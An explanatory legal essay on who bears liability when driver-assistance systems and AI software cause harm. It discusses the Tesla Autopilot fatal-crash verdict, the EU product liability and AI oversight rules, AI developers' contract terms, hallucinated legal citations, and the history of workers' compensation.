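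*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) separates the facts both sides accepted from those they disputed. McGee had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. It gave him no further alert until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

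McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour gave him roughly 11 seconds. He had also known that the car would not stop for signs, but he testified that he believed it would stop for a parked car. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked.

McGee often ignored the car's warnings. In the three months he owned the Tesla, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, including once on the fatal drive. After these lockouts he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not seriously restrict his use of the system.

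### The three proposed safeguards

Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, watched drivers with a camera, and programmed the car to brake for hazards outside its lane. In Tesla (2025), a motion asking the trial judge to overturn the verdict, the company answered each proposal, mainly by arguing that Florida law requires courts to judge a product by what was possible when it was made, and that these features were rare or unknown in 2019.

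Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road was a two-lane country road, but the car let McGee use Autosteer there. Tesla replied that more than 70 models then offered driver assistance and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location. Cadillac's system was a different product because it also let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's system depended on cameras and lane markings, not detailed maps, and industry guidance left the driver to decide where to use such a system.

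Camera monitoring was a little more common, since Tesla counted four cars that had it. Autopilot instead checked for a hand on the wheel, which some owners imitated with an orange or a water bottle, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's data showed that McGee kept his own hand on the wheel continuously for the last twenty seconds, while he was reaching for the phone with the other.

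Tesla's defence is strongest on automatic braking. The company said no car in 2019 could have stopped in these conditions, and that braking systems then were designed to react only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The sensors had detected the Tahoe in what Tesla calls "shadow mode", which collects data for future features but cannot control the car. Braking for everything beside the road would also have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

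A feature can be uncommon and still be reasonable to expect. Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. If Cadillac could limit its system to suitable roads in 2019, such a limit was possible, but it might not have made a Tesla safer. Tesla says the plaintiffs only speculated that it would have.

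Tesla could also have made drivers with repeated strikeouts wait much longer before using Autopilot again, a cheaper precaution that needed no camera or map. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had already recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers and limit automation to the conditions it was designed for, but Tesla did not respond. Four years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla introduced suspensions for inattentive drivers as part of a recall. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, thought such suspensions would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash.

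### Who was driving?

Tesla's broader argument is that its design could not have mattered because McGee was driving. Law360 reported that an accident expert told the jury McGee had overridden Autopilot and controlled the car for the last 75 seconds. Tesla said no car would have stopped when its driver was telling it to "go", and that distracted drivers crashed long before Autopilot existed. Moore accepted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars that lacked it.

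This argument is good for the last few seconds before the crash, which both sides agreed McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid, but weaker for the months before. McGee controlled the speed, but the car was steering, and he might not have spent so long reaching for the phone if he had needed to keep the car in its lane himself. No experiment can show what he would have done, but the plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that a safer design would probably have prevented the crash. Cummings's explanation, that McGee expected the car to cover for him, went further than anything McGee himself said.

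The test of control, knowledge, benefit and cost supports dividing responsibility between McGee and Tesla. McGee had a clear road and a brake pedal, and he knew he was not looking, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work and how easily a driver could reset it, knew about his strikeouts, and earned money from the feature. A longer lockout would have cost it little. The case for Tesla's share rests much more on the road limits and the driver monitoring than on the braking.

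Tesla's supporters worry that liability will discourage other companies from offering driver assistance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that nobody would have expected these safeguards in a car without Autopilot, so Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all. If driver assistance saves lives overall, a rule that discourages it could cause more deaths than it prevents. According to Law360, a Tesla representative told the jury that the company's cars reported fewer crashes with Autopilot on. But drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the system makes a given driver safer.

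The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot made drivers less attentive and that Tesla should have dealt with the danger it had created, not that adding one safety feature creates a duty to add every other one. Federal regulators later similarly found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did not do enough to keep them engaged. The Chamber's brief gives no example of a carmaker that withdrew driver assistance because of a lawsuit. Its concern is more convincing for shadow mode, because companies have a reason to collect less data if what a car's sensors detect during testing can later prove that the car should have braked.

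### The verdict and the missing two-thirds

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's payment follows from its share:

$59 million + $70 million = $129 million

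33% × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, for a total of $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer.

Neither Benavides nor Angulo was at fault, but Tesla owes them only a third of their losses because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. In a state with joint and several liability, they could collect the whole $129 million from Tesla, usually less anything McGee, the driver, had paid, and Tesla could try to recover from him what it paid beyond its share. Under Florida's rule, the victims bear the driver's share of the loss if he cannot pay it.

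An injured driver would be in a very different position. Suppose McGee had been the one hurt, with the same $129 million in losses and 67 per cent of the fault.

| Rule | Effect of the driver's fault | Driver recovers from Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Any carelessness ends the claim | $0 |
| Modified comparative fault | The claim fails if the driver's share passes a limit, usually 50 per cent | $0 |
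| Pure comparative fault | The driver loses only a share of damages equal to the share of fault | $42.57 million |

Under contributory negligence, a user's own carelessness defeats a negligence claim, though some states that keep this rule do not let ordinary carelessness defeat a strict-liability claim. Florida used pure comparative fault at the time of the crash, so McGee, the driver, could have recovered a third of his losses. For injuries since March 2023, Florida has barred recovery by anyone more than 50 per cent at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the driver would have recovered nothing in most states.

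Modified comparative fault makes small differences in blame very expensive. Under a limit of 50 per cent, a driver with exactly half the fault would recover $64.5 million, but one with 51 per cent would recover nothing. In the crash experiments by Awad and colleagues, the human monitoring a machine would have borne a little over half of the fault, and an injured driver with that share would lose the entire claim in most states.

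The bar also gives the maker less reason to improve the design. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School, and a driver who was not watching will often get more than half the blame. If such claims fail entirely, the maker pays for few of the deaths that a better design would prevent. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

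California still uses pure comparative fault, which makes claims by drivers more valuable there. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) describes Tesla's settlement of a California lawsuit over a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire engine. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled customers. The terms are confidential, and the case does not show how a jury would have divided the fault.

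### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she concluded that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in its July 2026 brief.

Tesla argued in its motion to Bloom that it was entitled to a new trial if just one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. That argument could undo the whole verdict even if most of the case against Tesla was sound. The automatic-braking theory looks like the weakest, so a court that accepted the argument might order a new trial without deciding whether Tesla should have limited Autopilot's use or monitored drivers better.

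Tesla also objects to evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes and its handling of data from McGee's car. According to Fortune, the company told the court that its failure to produce some of that data earlier was a mistake, not deception. Tesla argues in its motion that Bloom had found no bad faith, yet the plaintiffs still encouraged the jury to suspect a cover-up. If so, the evidence may have raised the punitive award without bearing on the car's design.

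The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak on its own, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly while causing the smaller share of the harm.

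Even if the award survives, the court may reduce it. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for using only Tesla's share, $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would reduce the total to $170.28 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million.

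Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply the lower cap. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a summary of an Electrek report, adds that SB 1616, a Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers, died in committee in March 2026. Its sponsor could introduce it again.

### The European Union's new directive

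A European court would treat the bystander's claim differently. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces a directive from 1985. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so cars sold earlier stay under the old rules.

The new directive keeps strict liability for defective products and makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that controls a product after sale, for example by sending updates, remains responsible for defects those updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

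Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, and the directive's introductory text counts some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes machine users make through lack of concentration. It adds that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. Both points would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, but the plaintiffs would still have needed to show that Autopilot was less safe than the public could expect in 2019.

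Under the same text, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, as in Andreas Matthias's example of a robot pet that learned to gallop, should remain liable for the harm it causes. Makers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

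Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

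A claimant can also have the court presume a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. For someone injured by driving software, these rules reduce the advantage a carmaker gets from holding the logs.

Under the directive, as under its predecessor, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can. If Tesla were liable for a defect under these rules, it would have to compensate Angulo for all his recoverable losses and could then seek a contribution from McGee under national law. If McGee had been injured, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation for his own fault. The directive sets no 50 per cent limit or formula, so the result for drivers may vary between countries.

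This protects bystanders better than Florida's rule because a driver's carelessness cannot reduce the victim's claim against the maker. But a bystander's own carelessness can still reduce it, so the maker can still easily argue that a pedestrian was looking at her phone. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not financial loss or discrimination alone. Someone wrongly refused a loan by lending software would have to rely on another law.

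### Competing American bills

American courts have no general rule that software is a product. Software in a car raises few difficulties because the car is plainly a product, but courts have often treated programs sold on their own as services or information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, but only insofar as the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled before a verdict.

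Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

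Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would move responsibility the other way by protecting AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works, what it is designed to do and how it is known to fail, and keep that information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. Like the learned intermediary doctrine for drugs and devices, the bill is based on the assumption that an informed professional can protect the client.

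That assumption holds only when the professional can check the output. An engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, so publishing the software's known weaknesses helps the engineer decide what to check. A doctor often cannot check a medical prediction this way. The RISE Act would give developers a reason to disclose more, but would weaken their financial reason to fix errors they had disclosed. The AI LEAD Act would preserve that financial reason, though developers of useful systems might face many lawsuits over mistakes that no reasonable design could prevent.

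Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. California has already passed a narrower law, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that someone else was at fault, and the law does not settle which of the people involved should be held responsible.

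## Contracts and oversight rules that make AI users answerable

Companies usually try to settle in advance, by contract, which of them will answer for an AI's mistakes. An AI model's developer writes terms for its customers, who write terms for their own customers, and each contract can move the duty to catch mistakes further from the developer. Laws that require human oversight can have a similar effect.

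Suppose a supermarket chain is hiring warehouse staff. A developer trained a language model, and a software vendor used it to build a program that summarises job applications. The supermarket is the deployer, and one of its recruiters reads the summaries. One summary wrongly states that an experienced forklift driver has no licence, and the recruiter rejects him. The model made the mistake, but the recruiter was the last person who could have caught it. The applicant is a bystander who did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

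### What the developers' terms require

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and must not use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job. A recruiter who pasted applications into a personal ChatGPT account to decide whom to hire would break this rule. The ban could protect applicants if OpenAI enforced it. Otherwise, it would mainly let OpenAI argue that it had never permitted the use that caused the harm.

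Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the business customer (in the example, the vendor) responsible for deciding whether the output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. The vendor must also warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. The duty to check therefore passes to the supermarket, and in practice to a recruiter who never dealt with Anthropic. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement similarly makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

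| | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses (2025) | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the output | User | Customer | Customer, who must also warn its users |
| Usual limit on what the developer owes | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
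| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Any arising from its use, if the user is a business | Those over its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those over its inputs or a breach of the usage rules |

The limits can leave a customer bearing nearly all of a loss. If the vendor pays the developer $20,000 a year and a court orders the vendor to pay rejected applicants $300,000, the vendor could usually recover at most $20,000 from the developer, and only if it had a valid claim. Anthropic's limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's business limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and both companies' limits apply only as far as the law permits.

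The last two rows of the table concern indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. Both developers promise to cover business customers if someone sues them because the AI's output infringes intellectual property rights such as copyright, and Google Cloud makes a similar promise. All three promises have conditions, and none covers output that is merely false.

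Customers can hardly check for copyright infringement because they cannot see everything the developer used to train the model. The same reasoning supports making developers cover factual errors that customers have no practical way to detect. But the harm from a factual error depends on how the customer uses the output, which the developer may not know. A false statement about a forklift licence is harmless in a practice exercise but can keep a real applicant from getting a job. That is a good reason for customers to bear some of the risk, but not almost all of it.

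Some contract terms closely follow the conditions under which the FDA exempts software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require health professionals using its healthcare product to verify information and not to rely "primarily or solely on the output". They also forbid using it to analyse medical images or heart traces. The terms turn conditions that help the company stay outside regulation into contractual duties for its customers.

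Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that current approaches to AI safety often shift the job of noticing and controlling risk onto operators and users, even when a design change could remove the hazard.

### Why an outsider can still sue

A contract binds only the parties to it, with limited exceptions. The forklift driver never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability limit and arbitration clause in those terms do not by themselves restrict his claim. The same is true of a pedestrian injured by a robot running the developer's model.

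The driver still needs a law that gives him a claim. Negligence law offers little help with a purely financial loss such as a missed job. His best chance might be discrimination law, if the program made more mistakes about applicants of his age or race. So he may recover nothing, but because of a gap in the general law, not because of the contract between the companies.

Contracts matter more in deciding which company finally pays. Suppose the vendor has promised to cover claims about its program, and the applicants sue the developer and win $300,000. The developer pays the applicants and recovers the money from the vendor. With or without that promise, the applicants receive the same amount unless one of the companies cannot pay, but the promise gives the developer less reason to fix the model. The developer may well be the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm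 at the lowest cost, since one improvement to the model could prevent the same mistake for thousands of customers.

Economists would reply that the vendor can demand a lower price for accepting the risk, or buy from a more careful developer. A large company can negotiate, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms and may have no good way to compare how often different models make a particular kind of mistake.

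### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have held lawyers responsible for failing to check an AI's work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and believed the answer. Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had kept defending the citations after the other side could not find the cases. He saw nothing improper in using AI for research, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

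In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were false. If each quotation took five minutes to look up, checking them all would have taken less than two hours. The lawyer had access to the real cases, was responsible for the filing and earned a fee from it. A duty to check therefore passes the test of control, knowledge, benefit and burden, even though software produced the false quotations.

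The court in *Noland* also declined to make the offender pay the other side's legal costs, partly because the opposing lawyers, who had not used the software, had not noticed the false quotations either. The duty to check is not entirely new, since lawyers have always had reason to read the cases their opponents cite. But invented cases add to that work, and the clients who have to pay for it did not choose the AI.

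### Companies that answer for their software

Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) even though the customer could also have checked the chatbot's answer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI, recounts the facts from a BBC report. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

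A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers. He added that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt could easily have clicked the link, but Air Canada could have fixed the chatbot's answer for every customer with one correction.

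Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) and the committee's analysis both state that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In the decision, however, that phrase is Rivers's summary of what the airline seemed to be suggesting. This makes the case weaker evidence that companies are trying to blame their software. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

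A German case tested whether a company can protect itself by telling readers to check. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the exemptions that European law gives to search engines and hosts of other people's material (LG München I, 2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court also considered it insufficient to include a disclaimer telling users to verify the information. Google said it would appeal.

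A disclaimer was especially unsuitable here because it warned readers, while the harm fell on the publisher. Readers could check the summary, but the publisher had no way to make each of them do so. The rejected forklift driver is in the same position, because a warning to the recruiter does not help him if she ignores it.

The supplier of hiring software may also have to answer to applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it did not make the employers' decisions. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let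 the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but the agency theory would let applicants sue the vendor as well as the employers. That matters when one program screens applicants for many firms, because the vendor may be able to see a pattern across all the rejections, while each employer sees only its own.

### Software that acts for its user

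AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping or answering email. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and communications, and monitor their accounts for mistaken purchases. The terms require oversight "appropriate to the task", which may not mean approving every action.

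Requiring a person to approve every action would often defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. If it handled 40 and each took a minute to review, she would spend two-thirds of her time supervising it. Checking only overall patterns would take less time, but some harms show up in the pattern only after they have happened.

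Baum and colleagues propose that the user set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the agent's records afterwards and improve the rules. In their example, the research leader might forbid the agent to share unpublished results and require it to ask before answering a journalist, which she can do without reading every message.

More controversially, they argue that a user who had this earlier opportunity to take precautions remains morally answerable for the outcome, even without being at fault. Being answerable here means owing others an explanation and a response, which is less than deserving blame. They also distinguish failures to specify the right rules from failures by the agent to follow them. The law should make this distinction too. The research leader could have prevented the leak if she forgot to mention confidentiality, but the developer had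 more control if she did mention it and the agent ignored her. OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for the agent's actions in both cases.

In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, a federal appeals court considered who acts when an agent shops online. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not enter the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out.

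Judge Smith's August decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) cancelled this order. The court held that the user probably "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the Act applies to a person or company that enters a computer, not to software. Amazon replied that the assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed it. The court was not persuaded on the evidence before it, but left open whether a company could control an agent enough that the company itself would count as entering the computer.

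Treating the user as the one entering the store protected the user in this case, although the decision might look like a transfer of responsibility from the company to its customer. Smith warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of case, including claims for injury or loss. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with its own users. A shopper could therefore be bound by one contract that makes her responsible for her agent and another that forbids her to use it.

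### Whom California's law protects

The ban in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers users of AI as well as developers. The bill behind it, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, after the Assembly approved the final amendments 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law mostly blocks an argument that no defendant had won with, as far as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew. Supporters wanted to rule it out before companies spent years testing it in court. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final law addresses this objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

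The law mainly helps the injured person, because no defendant can assign part of the fault to software that has no money and cannot appear in court. It does not favour users over developers. If the forklift driver had a valid claim, the supermarket could not argue that the model had acted on its own, and neither could the recruiter if he sued her personally. Either could still argue that the vendor or developer was at fault, but would need evidence that those companies probably control.

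Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' bank-lending experiments held a human more responsible when that person was paired with an AI. If jurors think the same way, an employee or small business using the software could receive too large a share of the blame. The law allows such defendants to show that they could not have foreseen the mistake, which helps those who used the software sensibly. A developer can use the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do. Courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to the defense the law forbids.

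### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between companies more explicitly than California's law does. For systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software for screening job applicants, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must enable them to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and follow the instructions for use.

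In the example, the vendor would have to explain that the program sometimes misses qualifications and give the recruiter a way to see the original application. The supermarket would have to train her, let her overrule the program and give her the support she needs to do so. The Act places these duties on the two companies, not the recruiter. The supermarket could still discipline her for missing an error, so how well the Act protects her depends partly on whether regulators examine her working conditions or only check that someone has her job title.

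According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the hiring duties apply, a job applicant in the EU has to rely on other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection. The new Product Liability Directive would not help him, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

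### Does human oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Second, promising human oversight can make a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Officials and vendors can then adopt it without fixing it, and blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors.

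Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the system. This would move the burden of proof from the employee who missed an error to the agency that relied on her to catch it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Effective oversight requires an overseer who can recognise a problem and has enough control to act on it, and an organisation that provides training, time and clear responsibilities. By this standard, a person who approves decisions but cannot change them is not providing effective oversight, even if the organisation's policy says they are.

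Gaube and colleagues also distinguish checking individual outputs from watching for patterns over days or weeks. A recruiter might never discover why one licence was missing, but an analyst comparing thousands of summaries could notice that the program misses licences listed in a table. The vendor could then fix the fault for everyone. Watching for patterns avoids some of the limits of human attention, though it comes too late for the first applicants affected.

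This only partly answers Green. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes impossible, and that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their framework describes what organisations should provide and test, but does not show that they will do so. The two sides still disagree mostly about what should happen when evidence is missing. If an organisation would use the software anyway, even a weak human check may prevent some mistakes. But if the promise of a check persuades it to use the software, Green has a much stronger case for demanding evidence in advance.

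### How much checking one person can do

Suppose the recruiter receives 300 summaries a day and has seven hours, or 420 minutes, to review them. That gives her 84 seconds for each. Comparing a summary properly with the original application takes four minutes, so checking all of them would take

300 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

In one day she can properly check only 105 applications, or 35 per cent. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the summaries, or six a day, contain a serious error, and that she notices 80 per cent of the errors in the applications she checks. If she chooses applications at random, she will catch on average

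6 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 1.7 errors

The vendor could improve her chances by having the program flag low-confidence summaries. If it flagged 100 summaries containing five of the six errors, she could check them all in 400 minutes and would catch four of those errors. The supermarket could instead employ three recruiters, who would have time to check every summary.

| Arrangement | Recruiters | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
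|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Checks of flagged summaries | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Checks of every summary | 3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

These figures are invented, but they show which duties are realistic. The recruiter can reasonably be required to check the flagged applications carefully and report mistakes she notices, but not to catch all six errors, because even three recruiters would miss some. A contract that makes the customer responsible for evaluating every output gives her no more time. The supermarket decides how many summaries she receives, and the vendor decides whether the program flags doubtful ones, so they are mainly responsible for the errors she has no time to find.

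Checking every summary might also remove the reason for buying the software. If reading an application without a summary also takes four minutes, three recruiters could do the whole job without the software. The supermarket saves money only by leaving some summaries unchecked, which is a good reason for it to bear the cost of the resulting errors.

The supermarket could also show applicants their summaries and invite corrections. This would be useful, since the forklift driver knows whether he has a licence and could spot the mistake in two minutes. But if all 300 applicants checked their summaries, they would together spend ten hours a day on unpaid work, and some might miss the message or have trouble reading it. Inviting corrections is reasonable, but treating silence as agreement that the summary is correct would make applicants responsible for mistakes in software they never chose.

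## Compensation that does not depend on the victim's care

A company that injures someone can often pay less, or nothing, by showing that the victim was careless. Some legislatures have removed that defense by making whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the injuries it causes, without first considering how careful the victim was. American states began doing this for workers in 1911. France, the Netherlands and Germany have done it, to different degrees, for people hit by cars.

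### How injured workers used to lose

Before these laws, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, as the economic historian Price Fishback explains, the employer could escape liability with any of three defences:

- **Contributory negligence:** the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury.
- **Assumption of risk:** the worker had known of the danger and accepted it by taking the job.
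- **The fellow-servant rule:** another worker had caused the accident.

Suppose a man lost his hand because a colleague started a press too early. The employer could argue that the colleague was to blame, that everyone knew the press was dangerous, and that the man should have kept his hand clear. Even if all of this was true, the employer had bought the press, set the pace of work and hired the colleague, and only the employer could have fitted a guard.

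Most claims settled before trial, but the defences left workers with little bargaining power. In samples of fatal accidents, only about half of the families received any payment, and those payments averaged about one year's income.

### The bargain

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Employers now had to pay for accidents that arose from the job, even when the injured worker had been careless. The main exceptions were for workers who were drunk or had maliciously caused their own accidents.

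In return, workers generally gave up the right to sue their employers, and with it the chance of full damages, including damages for pain. The new payments replaced at most about two-thirds of lost wages, usually up to a weekly maximum, and began after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. Spieler (2019), in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*, writes that workers received limited benefits and employers received protection from further liability.

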